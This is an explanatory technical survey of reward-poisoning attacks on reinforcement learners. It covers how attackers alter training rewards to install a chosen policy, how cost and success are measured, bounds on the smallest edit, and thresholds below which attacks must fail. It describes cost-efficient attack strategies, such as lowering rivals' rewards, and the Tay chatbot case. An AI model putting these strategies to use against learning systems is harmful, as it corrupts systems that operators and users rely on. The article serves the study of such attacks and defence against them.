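# Reward poisoning of reinforcement learners: which policies an attacker can install, and at what cost

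## What is reward poisoning, and how are an attack's success and cost measured?

Reward poisoning is an attack on a reinforcement learning system while it trains. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that have earned the highest rewards. The attacker changes the rewards before they reach the learner so that it learns to behave as the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't alter the learner's code or anything else the learner observes. Researchers distinguish reward poisoning from test-time attacks, which feed altered inputs to a trained system without changing its learned behaviour.

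A news site might use software that picks an article for each visitor and counts a click as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. An outsider with a few thousand fake accounts can click on one publisher's articles and ignore all others, and the software will gradually favor that publisher because it learns only from clicks. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give a similar example in which an attacker makes a site always show readers of one political camp articles that reinforce their opinions or convert them. They also point out that large systems often choose the action, collect the reward and update the policy in separate places, so an attacker can tamper with the numbers passed between them.

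Rewards in commercial products commonly come from strangers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses online reinforcement learning to improve the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case of hostile feedback, in which a group of Twitter users taught the chatbot Tay to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is an imperfect example, because those users supplied remarks and the theory concerns altered reward numbers, but it does show that people will make the effort to give a learning system hostile feedback.

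Theorists study which behaviours an attacker can install by poisoning rewards, and the minimum cost of a successful attack. Published answers can look contradictory, often because the papers measure success and cost differently.

### States, actions and values

Theorists describe the learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process. A small version of the news site has all the parts.

A state is the situation in which the learner chooses, here a fresh or a tired visitor. An action is a choice open to the learner, here showing an in-depth report or a piece of gossip. Transitions are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. In this example, gossip always leaves the visitor tired and an in-depth report always leaves the visitor fresh. The reward R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, so a value of 0.5 means that half of such visitors click.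 The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is multiplied into a reward's weight once for each round of delay. With γ = 0.9, a click two rounds from now has 0.81 times the weight of a click now. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "always show the in-depth report".

The optimal Q-value of an action, Q\*(s, a), is the discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s now and chooses as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the equation

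Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (average over next states s′ of max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)).

| Visitor | Article shown | Average reward | Visitor afterwards | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | in-depth | 0.5 | fresh | 5.00 |
| fresh | gossip | 0.6 | tired | 4.83 |
| tired | in-depth | 0.2 | fresh | 4.70 |
| tired | gossip | 0.1 | tired | 4.33 |

A fresh visitor who always gets in-depth reports yields 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + ... = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Gossip yields more immediately, 0.6, but leaves the visitor tired, and a tired visitor is worth only 4.70, so the total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 4.70 = 4.83. An action's gap is how far its total falls below that of the best action in the same state. For gossip shown to a fresh visitor, the gap is 5 − 4.83 = 0.17.

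Some papers use the average reward per round over an endless run, or the total reward within each episode of fixed length H, instead of discounting rewards. In the episodic papers, T, the length of the run, is the number of episodes rather than rounds.

### Two kinds of learner

Most of the results concern one of two types of learner. The first is Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. This learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for each state and action. In each round it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks an action at random, so that it goes on testing its alternatives. The number ε is the exploration rate. Write r for the true reward and δ for the attacker's change to it. After moving from state s to state s′ the learner updates one entry:

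Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The attacker's whole influence on the learner enters through δ.

Suppose the learner's table holds the correct values from the news site, α is 0.1, and a fresh visitor clicks on an in-depth report. Without an attack, the estimate rises from 5.00 to 5.05. If the attacker erases the click (δ = −1), it falls to 4.95. Four erased clicks in a row bring it to 4.80, below the 4.83 for gossip, so the learner now prefers gossip. But four visitors who did not click would have had the same effect, and with honest rewards the estimates would later recover. It is therefore easy to change the learner's preference briefly, but an attacker has to make the change last.

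The other type is the no-regret learner, which researchers define by a guarantee rather than by a particular algorithm. Regret is the reward a learner loses, over a run, compared with always following the best policy. In the average-reward setting,

Regret(T) = T · (average reward of the best policy) − (total reward the learner collected in T rounds).

A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret grows like the square root of T, the learner loses about 100 units in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 units in a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. UCRL, which treats rarely tried actions optimistically, has a guarantee of this sort. An ε-greedy learner with a fixed ε does not, because it keeps making random choices, some of which are bad.

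The guarantee applies to the rewards the learner receives. Under attack, a learner can have very low regret measured on the poisoned rewards but very high regret measured on the true ones, and it cannot determine its true regret from its own records.

### The attack, round by round

The attacker sits between the environment and the learner, and each round goes as follows:

1. In state s, the learner takes an action a.
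2. The environment produces a reward r and moves to the next state s′.
3. The attacker, having observed all of this, picks δ and passes r + δ on to the learner.
4. The learner updates on r + δ, and the next round starts.

The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, π†. The action that π† prescribes in a state is that state's target action. Zhang and colleagues also allow for an attacker who has a preference in only a few states.

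The simplest way to choose δ is to set a false reward table at the start and keep it. The learner then trains in an environment with the true transitions and false but fixed rewards. The learner's own guarantees help the attacker here, because an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy will find the best policy of the false environment. An attacker can also vary δ with the learner's current estimates, which is sometimes much faster.

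Papers differ in what they let the attacker know. A white-box attacker knows the environment's rewards and transitions, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them or attack without them. Either kind may or may not know the learner's algorithm, and the literature covers all four combinations. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, and can see the Q-table as it changes. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), the attacker knows the environment but not the algorithm. Jun and colleagues' attacker knows the algorithm but not the average rewards. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu and Singh (2023), the attacker knows neither the environment nor the algorithm.

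### What "cost" means

Four different quantities go by the name of cost, or play its part, in these papers.

- The per-step bound Δ is the largest amount by which the attacker may change any single reward, so |δ| ≤ Δ in every round.
- The total cost C is the sum of |δ| over the whole training run.
- The off-target rounds J are the rounds in which the learner's preferred actions differ from the target policy's.
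- The size of a one-off change is the distance between the true reward table and the false one, which authors measure by the largest altered entry or by some total over all the entries.

Each measure suits a different attacker. Δ matters to an attacker who fears a filter that flags unusual individual rewards, and C matters to one who pays for every fake click. The one-off measure fits an attacker who edits a simulator or a reward table once, before training begins. Zhang and colleagues call J the attack cost, but it counts rounds rather than alterations, so it is closer to the total time the attacker waits for the learner to adopt the desired policy.

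The measures can disagree badly. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks on a corridor of five cells in which every move costs 0.1 and reaching the far right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wanted a learner that, at the left-most cell, keeps walking into the wall. One attack, with changes of at most 0.2 per reward, left the learner off target for about 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. Another, with changes of up to 1, needed about 30. The first attack is five times cheaper by Δ and some three hundred times dearer by J. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the second attack also read the learner's Q-table and adapted to it.)

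The letters also differ across papers. Xu and Singh write B for the largest single change and C for the expected total. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), C is a fifth quantity, the number of training steps in which the attacker changes the reward. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, track both the number of changes and their summed size. When C is the total change and Δ the largest single change, C is never more than Δ times the number of altered rounds. C can therefore be large in a long run even when Δ is small. For example, a change of 0.01 in each of ten million rounds adds up to 100,000.

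### What "success" means

The simplest definition of success, which involves no learner, requires the target policy to outperform every other policy by at least a margin m under the poisoned rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues use this definition for a victim that receives the false reward table and computes its best policy directly. The margin rules out ties, which would let the victim choose a different policy.

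Suppose the target policy on the news site is to show gossip to fresh visitors and in-depth reports to tired ones. An attacker can install this policy by lowering the average reward for showing in-depth reports to fresh visitors from 0.5 to 0.4. Starting from a fresh visitor, the target policy is then worth about 4.11 and the next-best policy 4.00, a margin of roughly 0.1.

When the victim learns as it goes, an attack's success has to be measured over time. Jun and colleagues study this in a bandit, an environment with a single state where the learner only has to find the best of several actions. They call an attack successful when the learner takes the target action in T − o(T) of T rounds, where o(T) is any quantity that grows more slowly than T. The share of rounds in which the learner does something else therefore shrinks to zero as T grows. In one of their simulations, a learner with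 two actions took the target action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the criterion to environments with many states and add a limit on cost. They count an environment as attackable only if, for any no-regret learner, some attack achieves T − o(T) at a total cost that is also o(T). Such a total cost is called sublinear, meaning that the cost per round goes to zero.

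Zhang and colleagues instead require J to be finite, which means that after some round, a target action always ranks first in the learner's table in every state the attacker cares about. They call such an attack feasible, and much of their analysis concerns how large Δ must be for one to exist.

For a learner that always acts on its preferences, the finite-J criterion is stricter than the vanishing-share one. A learner that strays in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets only the vanishing-share criterion, because it strays ever more rarely but never stops. For an ε-greedy learner, a finite J doesn't guarantee a vanishing share, because J depends on the learner's preferences, whereas the share depends on its actions. With ε fixed at 0.1 and two actions per state, a learner whose preferences match the target policy still takes the other action in 5% of rounds, so J is finite but the share of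 stray actions never vanishes.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) showed this effect experimentally in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of their first paper, by attacking both types of learner in two small environments. Against UCRL, the share of off-target actions and the average cost per round kept falling. Against Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate of 0.001, both levelled off. Random actions kept adding to the attacker's cost, so the total grew in proportion to the length of the run, though at a low rate.

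### Why cheap attacks leave target actions alone

An attacker can make an inferior action look best by raising its reward or by lowering the rewards of competing actions. The two methods differ greatly in total cost.

Suppose a site chooses between two articles with click rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker wants it to show the second. To put the second article ahead by 0.02, the attacker has to shift the difference in rewards by 0.12. It can split the change, adding 0.06 to the second article's reward and subtracting 0.06 from the first's, or it can subtract the full 0.12 from the first article's reward only. Suppose the learner shows the first article in 1,000 of 100,000 rounds under either plan. The split plan changes the reward by 0.06 in every round, for a total cost of 6,000. The other plan changes it by 0.12 in 1,000 rounds, for a total cost of 120. The split plan's largest single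 change is half the size of the other's, but its total cost is 50 times as high.

A successful attack makes the learner take target actions in almost every round. If the attacker changes the reward of the target action in some state by c, and the target policy spends a share p of its time in that state, the total cost over T rounds is at least about c · p · T, which grows in proportion to T however small c is. Jun and colleagues made this argument for bandits in 2018, when they advised lowering the rewards of the other actions instead of raising the target's. Rakhsha and colleagues require the false reward table to match the true one at every target action, and they call attacks that meet this constraint non-target-only. The better such an attack works, the less often the attacker has to change a reward, with the frequency depending on the learner's regret.

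A sublinear cost rules out only changes to the target's rewards that never fade. An attacker could still raise those rewards for the first few hundred rounds to speed up learning and then stop, which adds only a fixed amount to the total cost.

Rakhsha and colleagues compared unrestricted and non-target-only attacks on a chain of four states. When an attack could alter any entry of the reward table, the one-off change, measured by its largest entry, could be much smaller than under the non-target-only rule. Against a UCRL learner, however, the unrestricted attack's total cost grew linearly with time, while the non-target-only attack's average cost kept falling.

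So the rule follows from the choice of C as the measure, and it need not apply in papers that use a different one. Zhang and colleagues, who limit Δ and count J, build one of their attacks by raising the values of target actions and lowering those of all the others by the same amount. This is the split plan again, which is sensible for an attacker who cares only about the largest single change. The rule also restricts the attacker to lowering the rewards of other actions, which is not always possible, since a click-based reward cannot go below zero.

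## How much must the rewards change to make a target policy optimal?

The easiest victim to analyse is a planner, which knows the transitions, reads a table of average rewards and computes the best policy for that table. The attacker edits the table once, before the planner reads it, and the cost of the attack is the size of the edit. Because the planner doesn't learn by trial and error, this cost depends only on the environment, the target policy and the margin m by which that policy must outperform every other policy.

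In their first paper, Rakhsha and colleagues rank policies by average reward per round over an endless run. Call this a policy's score, ρ(π). If the policy spends a share μ(s) of its rounds in state s, then

ρ(π) = sum over states s of μ(s) · R(s, π(s)).

The analysis assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, so μ(s), the share of time a policy spends in state s, is never zero. The attacker changes only the rewards, so these shares stay fixed and each policy's score is a weighted sum of the rewards. Finding the smallest change that makes the target policy optimal is then a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints. Standard software solves it in about a hundredth of a second for four states and in under a second for 100.

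### Why it is enough to beat the neighbours

The target policy has to outperform every other policy by m. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target policy's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, or 100 in this example.

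The proof rests on an identity from earlier work on Markov decision processes. Let V(s) be the value of following the target policy from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and following the target policy afterwards. (In the average-reward setting both count only reward above the policy's own average, which keeps the sums finite.) For any rival π′ that spends a share μ′(s) of its time in state s,

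ρ(π†) − ρ(π′) = sum over states s of μ′(s) · [V(s) − Q(s, π′(s))].

For a neighbour, the sum has only one non-zero term. So if the target policy beats every neighbour, V(s) must exceed Q(s, a) for every non-target action, which means the target policy beats every other policy too.

The target policy beats every other policy by at least m. Suppose a rival differs from it in five states. Since the target policy has the higher score, the same identity, with values computed for the rival, implies that the rival would gain by switching to the target action in at least one of those states. After the switch, the same argument applies to the new policy, and it can be repeated until only one difference remains. The resulting policy is a neighbour, which the target policy beats by m. None of the switches lowered the score, so the original rival scores no higher than this neighbour.

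### The target disadvantage

Take the neighbour that chooses action a in state s, and let μ(s) be the share of time this neighbour spends in s. Rakhsha and colleagues define

χₘ(s, a) = max(0, [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + m] / μ(s))

for every non-target action, and set χ to zero for target actions. The division by μ(s) looks odd until the identity goes in. It turns the difference in scores into a difference in values:

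χₘ(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + m/μ(s)).

When m = 0, χ is the positive part of Q(s, a) − V(s). This is the target disadvantage, which is how much more action a is worth than the target action if the planner follows the target policy afterwards.

A positive margin m adds m/μ(s) to the lead in value that the target action needs at s, where 1/μ(s) is the average number of rounds between the neighbour's visits to s. The same margin therefore requires larger reward changes in states the neighbour rarely visits. If the neighbour returns to s only every 50 rounds, a margin of 0.1 in score requires a lead of 5 in value, because the wrong action is taken at s, and so lowers the average, only once in 50 rounds.

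The same formulas hold for discounted rewards, which Rakhsha and colleagues cover in the extended version of their paper. On the news site with γ = 0.9, the target policy is again gossip for fresh visitors and in-depth reports for tired ones. Under this policy, a fresh visitor is worth 4.105. Showing that visitor one in-depth report and then returning to the target policy is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.105 = 4.195, so χ is 0.09. For tired visitors, the target action is already better (3.895 against 3.605), so χ is zero. The gap for gossip in the fresh state was 0.17, nearly twice as large, because the gap is calculated with the best possible choices afterwards. An attacker keeping the site on the target policy doesn't have to overcome the value of those better choices.

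### Every policy is within reach

If the attacker may write any numbers into the table, no target policy is out of reach. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, prove this for discounted rewards by working backwards. They start from the Q-table they want the planner to compute, with m for each target action and 0 for everything else. Then they solve the equation for the optimal Q-value for the rewards:

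R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average over next states s′ of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

Every state has value m in this table, so the average value of the next state is m whatever the transitions are. The rewards are therefore (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for all others. An attacker could choose these rewards without knowing anything about the environment, though they may change the original rewards far more than necessary.

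The result depends on the attacker being free to set each reward separately and to any value. Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker cannot reach some target policies when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In the linear environments of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, an action affects rewards and transitions only through a list of features, so no reward that is linear in those features can separate two actions with the same list. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker influences the victim only through a second agent's behaviour, and in general cannot force a target policy.

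Ma and colleagues also study a second kind of victim, a controller that fits a quadratic loss to its data and computes the best linear rule for steering a system. The attacker can install only rules that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

### The cheapest edit that leaves target actions alone

A non-target-only attacker has a simple best move, which is to subtract χ from the table:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − χₘ(s, a).

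This holds because the neighbour that takes action a in state s takes target actions everywhere else, and the rewards of target actions are fixed. Only lowering R(s, a) can lower its score, and lowering that entry by x lowers the score by μ(s) · x. The score must fall by at least ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + m, so x must be at least χₘ(s, a). Each entry appears in only one condition, so the attacker can choose each change separately, and the result is the smallest edit whether size means the largest change, the sum of the changes or anything in between.

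On the news site, this means lowering the reward for showing in-depth reports to fresh visitors from 0.5 to 0.41, which produces a tie. The cut to 0.4 in the earlier example was therefore close to the minimum.

### Upper and lower bounds on the edit

An attacker who may also alter target actions can often do better. Write ‖x‖∞ for the largest entry of a table x, ignoring signs, and ‖x‖ₚ for its p-norm: raise the size of each entry to the power p, add, and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the plain sum. For average rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cheapest edit satisfies

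(α/2) · ‖χₘ‖∞ ≤ ‖R̂ − R‖ₚ ≤ ‖χₘ‖ₚ.

The right-hand side is the cost of subtracting χ, which the attacker can always do. On the left, α is a mixing coefficient, unrelated to the learning rate that is also written α. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. The overlap is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 if both pairs lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 0 if they have no next state in common.

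An environment with one state and two actions attains both bounds. Suppose the actions have rewards of 1 and 0.4, and the second is the target. Both actions lead back to the same state, so α is 1 and, with m = 0, the disadvantage χ is the difference in rewards, 0.6. The bounds on the largest single change are then 0.3 and 0.6. The attacker achieves 0.3 by lowering the first reward and raising the second until both are 0.7. If the attacker cannot change the second reward, the first has to fall to 0.4, a change of 0.6. These edits produce exact ties, and requiring a margin of 0.1 raises the two figures to 0.35 and 0.7. Without the margin, the changes total 0.6 in both cases, so being able to change the target action's reward does not reduce the sum.

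The proof of the lower bound tracks the effect of an edit over time. Let c be the largest change to any reward. The edit shifts every entry of the target policy's Q-table, some up and some down. The proof tracks the spread of these shifts, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest.

1. At the pair where χ is largest, the target action has to go from trailing to leading by m/μ(s). Its shift must exceed the other action's by at least ‖χₘ‖∞, so the spread is at least that large.
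2. The shift in an entry comes partly from its own reward, which moves by at most c in either direction. This contributes at most 2c to the spread.
3. The rest comes from shifts in the value of the next states. Any two actions share at least a fraction α of their next states, so this part contributes at most (1 − α) times the spread.

Together these give spread ≤ 2c + (1 − α) · spread, so spread ≤ 2c/α. The spread is at least ‖χₘ‖∞, so c is at least (α/2) · ‖χₘ‖∞. Every p-norm is at least as large as the largest entry, so the bound holds for every p.

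With discounting, the effect of an edit fades for a second reason, and γ(1 − α) replaces 1 − α in the third step. By the corresponding lemma in the extended paper, the factor α/2 becomes

(1 − γ + γα)/2,

which returns to α/2 at γ = 1. The news site needs this version. Gossip and in-depth reports lead to different states with certainty, so α is 0 and the average-reward bound is empty. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 0.05, and the largest change must be at least 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. The attacker really needs about 0.045, achieved by raising both target rewards by that amount and lowering the reward for in-depth reports to fresh visitors by the same. The lower bound is valid here but ten times too low.

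### How much an unrestricted attacker can save

If we measure an attack by its largest change to any single reward, the upper bound is at least twice what the attacker needs. The attacker can raise every target action's reward by ½‖χₘ‖∞ and lower every other reward by the same amount. Raising all target rewards equally makes every state more valuable by the same amount, so it doesn't alter which next states are worth reaching. Every non-target action therefore loses ‖χₘ‖∞ relative to the target action in the same state, which is enough to make the target policy optimal. The smallest possible maximum change lies between (α/2)‖χₘ‖∞ and ½‖χₘ‖∞, and is exactly ½‖χₘ‖∞ when α is 1.

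When α is small, the saving can be much larger. For example, a video site might have a home page and two channels, X and Y. The software sends a visitor on the home page to one of the channels, and a visitor on a channel stays there. In each round this happens with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the visitor instead lands on one of the three pages at random. The reward is 1 for each round spent watching X and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the software to send visitors to Y.

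A visitor on X is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 more than a visitor on Y. The software's choice succeeds with probability 0.9, so χ is 9. Any two pairs with different intended destinations overlap by 0.1, so α = 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

| Reward for | True | Smallest maximum change | Target actions untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| sending a visitor to X | 0 | −0.45 | −9 |
| sending a visitor to Y (target) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
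| watching X | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| watching Y | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The third column meets the lower bound exactly. With those rewards, X is worth only 10 × 0.1 = 1 more than Y, or 0.9 after allowing for failed choices, and the 0.9 difference between the two rewards on the home page cancels it. Small changes on the channels go a long way because visitors stay there for many rounds. The non-target-only attacker can't touch those rewards (a channel's only action counts as a target action) and has to put the whole correction into one entry, so the largest change is 20 times as big. (By total cost against a learner in training, the comparison reverses.)

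The example also shows that a mildly bad target can require a large edit. Sending visitors to Y gives an average reward of 0.33 per round, while the best policy gives 0.63. The loss is 0.30 per round, but the home page comes up in only one round in 30, so the required edit is 0.30 × 30 = 9. In general, the identity for policy scores implies that ‖χ₀‖∞ lies between the target policy's loss per round and that loss divided by the smallest μ(s) among the neighbours. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds of this form on the cost of forcing a policy, and both grow linearly with the gap between that policy's score and the best score.

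### Where the lower bound came from

Rakhsha and colleagues adapted their lower bound from the work of Ma and colleagues, in which the victim plans from a batch of records. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The victim estimates the transitions from the records, averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair, and computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker can change only the recorded rewards.

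Their measure of how bad the target policy is uses optimal Q-values. Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best non-target action beats the target action in Q\*, plus the margin, or zero if that is negative. Their margin applies to the Q-values in each state and not to policy scores. With T records in total and at least n records of every pair, the cheapest attack satisfies

½(1 − γ) · G · n^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · G · T^(1/p).

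An attacker can raise the Q-value of every target action by G/2, lower all the others by G/2, and compute the rewards that produce this table. No reward then changes by more than (1 + γ)G/2, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because some Q-value has to move by at least G/2, and moving a Q-value by x takes a change of at least (1 − γ)x in some reward. The powers of n and T appear because the victim averages rewards. To move an average of 50 rewards by 0.1, an attacker can do no better than shift all 50 by 0.1, so the summed change grows with the amount of data even though the largest change does not.

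For the largest change, the upper bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one. This ratio is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In environments where the mixing coefficient α is positive, using it avoids this growth. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bounds of Rakhsha and colleagues differ by a factor of about 18, and they stay within a factor of 20 even without discounting.

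Neither pair of bounds is always tighter. On the news site, G is 0.17 and χ is 0.09, so the older lower bound is tighter (0.0085 against 0.0045), but the newer upper bound is tighter (0.09 against 0.16).

Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states, A and B. Staying in a state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other gives 0, and γ is 0.9, so staying has a value of 10 and moving has a value of 9. The attacker wants the victim always to move, with a margin of 1, and the data contain one record of each state-action pair. The solver swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. These four changes of size 1 have a 2-norm of 2, well within the bounds of 0.1 and 3.8.

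In larger tests, the attack diverted a planner in a maze to a more distant exit. The change to the rewards had a 2-norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. Another attack altered 400 recorded rewards to make a simulated vehicle stop one unit away from its proper destination. That change had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. These ratios make the changes look slightly smaller than they are, because the norm of the original rewards includes many records that don't affect the choice between the two policies. It is better to compare the changes with the target policy's disadvantage, which is the quantity used in the bounds.

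*Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to several learners that share a data set. It uses the cost of poisoning each stage of the game separately to bound the cost of the whole attack. The analogue of χ is a "dominance gap" for each learner and each combination of the others' actions, and the learners' uncertainty about their data can increase this gap.

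### The four-state chain

Rakhsha and colleagues compared their attacks using a four-state chain with two actions, left and right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. The reward is 0.5 in two of the states and −0.5 in a third, whichever action the planner takes. The target policy was to go right in every state. The experimenters varied the fourth state's reward between −5 and 5, and the margin between 0 and 1.

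Reward attacks succeeded at every margin, as the theorem guarantees. Their cost rose with the margin because of the term m/μ(s). Random jumps alone bring the planner to each state in at least one round in 40, so a margin of m adds at most 40m to an entry of χ. Attacks that changed only the transitions became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85.

The bounds are also consistent with the large difference in maximum change between non-target-only and unrestricted attacks on this chain. Its α is 0.1, as on the video site, so the bounds allow the maximum changes to differ by a factor of up to 20. A second environment with nine states gave the same pattern. In the extended paper, Rakhsha and colleagues repeated the tests with γ = 0.99. Reward attacks were again possible at every margin, though larger margins required larger changes. They also let the attacker alter rewards and transitions together,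 which could require much smaller changes than altering either alone.

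## How small can each perturbation be before the attack must fail?

A planner reads the false reward table once, whereas a Q-learner receives rewards one at a time. An attacker who watches it learn can lower an action's reward in one round and raise it in the next, so the lower bounds for planners don't show what small changes can do to a learner. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this question for Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. Their attacker may use any strategy, including one that reads the learner's Q-table, as long as no single change exceeds a bound Δ. They derive two values of Δ below which attacks must fail and one above which a successful attack exists.

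### How far poisoned values can drift

The safety thresholds rest on a bound on the learner's Q-table. Whatever the attacker does, every entry ends up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimal Q-value. Writing Qₜ for the learner's table in round t, for all late enough rounds

Q\*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Qₜ(s, a) ≤ Q\*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ).

The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which a fixed exploration rate ensures if random behaviour can reach every state. It also requires the learning rates α to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n at the n-th visit to a state-action pair meets both requirements on α.

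The proof compares the real learner with two imaginary ones.

1. Take the run as it happened under attack, with its states, its actions and the original rewards. One imaginary learner goes through the same run but receives r + Δ in every round, and another receives r − Δ. All three start from the same table and use the same learning rates.
2. The entries of the learner paid r + Δ never fall below the real learner's. They are equal at the start. If the order holds after some round, then in the next round the better-paid learner has an old entry at least as high, a reward at least as high (because δ ≤ Δ) and a next state worth at least as much. The new entry is a weighted sum of these with positive weights, so the order survives. The same argument in reverse keeps the entries of the learner paid r − Δ from rising above the real ones.
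3. Each imaginary learner trains on rewards that differ from the true ones by a constant, so the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to it. It doesn't matter that the imaginary learners might have preferred other actions. Q-learning converges whatever rule picks the actions, provided every state-action pair keeps coming up.
4. A bonus of Δ in every round adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + ... = Δ/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. The two imaginary tables therefore converge to Q\* + Δ/(1 − γ) and Q\* − Δ/(1 − γ), with the real table between them.

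The imaginary tables may approach their limits from outside, so the bound holds only up to an error that shrinks to zero. This error doesn't affect the thresholds below, because they require Δ to be strictly smaller than a given value. The real learner's table doesn't have to converge, so the attacker may keep changing its strategy.

An attacker can reach either end of the bound by always adding Δ or always subtracting it, but this shifts all the entries by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. To change which action the learner prefers, the attacker has to lower one action's value while raising another's, and the theorem doesn't show how far the attacker can move them in opposite directions.

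### Two safety thresholds

On the news site with γ = 0.9, the true Q-value of showing a fresh visitor an in-depth report is 5.00, and that of showing gossip is 4.83. If Δ is 0.005, no entry can drift by more than 0.05 in the long run. The value for in-depth reports then stays at least 4.95 and the value for gossip at most 4.88, so the learner ranks them correctly. The two ranges first touch at Δ = 0.0085, when each entry can drift by 0.085, half the 0.17 gap between the true values.

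In general, the best action in a state keeps its lead if the gap is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ). This holds in every state at once if Δ is below

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × (smallest gap in any state).

Below Δ₁ the learner eventually prefers the truly optimal actions everywhere, even though it uses no defence.

An attacker with a particular target policy faces a stricter requirement, because it has to overturn the true ranking in every state where the target action isn't the best one. One state where it can't do so is enough to defeat it. The relevant gap is therefore the largest:

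Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × (largest gap of a target action).

If the attacker would accept several actions in a state, the best of them counts.

The news site shows how the two thresholds can differ. Suppose the attacker wants the site to show gossip to all visitors. The gaps are 0.17 for fresh visitors and 0.37 for tired ones, so Δ₁ is 0.0085 and Δ₂ is 0.0185. An attacker limited to changes of 0.015 cannot keep the learner on this target, but it might still prevent the learner from settling on the best policy, which the theorem doesn't rule out. If the attacker wants gossip shown only to fresh visitors, both thresholds are 0.0085.

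An operator can also use the bound to check a table that an attacker may have poisoned. Suppose the operator knows that no reward changed by more than Δ. If, late in training, one action's value in the table exceeds those of all other actions in the same state by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), that action must also be the best under the true rewards. However, it is difficult to know when training has gone on long enough, because the theorem does not specify a time after which the bound holds.

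### An earlier radius for fixed falsifications

Huang and Zhu (2019) had already derived the formula for Δ₂ in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, under a stronger restriction on the attacker. Their learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and their attacker must report the same false cost every time a state-action pair recurs. They call such attacks stealthy because consistent falsifications are hard to detect.

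Under consistent false costs, Q-learning converges to the Q-values a planner would compute from those costs, so moving one Q-value by x again requires changing some cost by at least (1 − γ)x. Let D be the size of the smallest change to the Q-table that ranks the target actions first, measured by the largest change to any entry. The attacker must therefore change some cost by at least (1 − γ)D. Huang and Zhu call the set of cost changes below this bound the robust region. The smallest change that closes a gap between two Q-values moves each halfway, so D is half the largest gap and (1 − γ)D equals Δ₂.

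Their example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the learner can open or shut, with γ = 0.8. The attacker wants the valve shut at the highest level, which would make the reservoir overflow. Under the true costs, shutting it there has a long-run cost of 8.71 and opening it has a cost of −26.61 (negative because the electricity brings in income). The gap is 35.32 and D is 17.66, so the attack must fail unless it changes some cost by at least 3.53.

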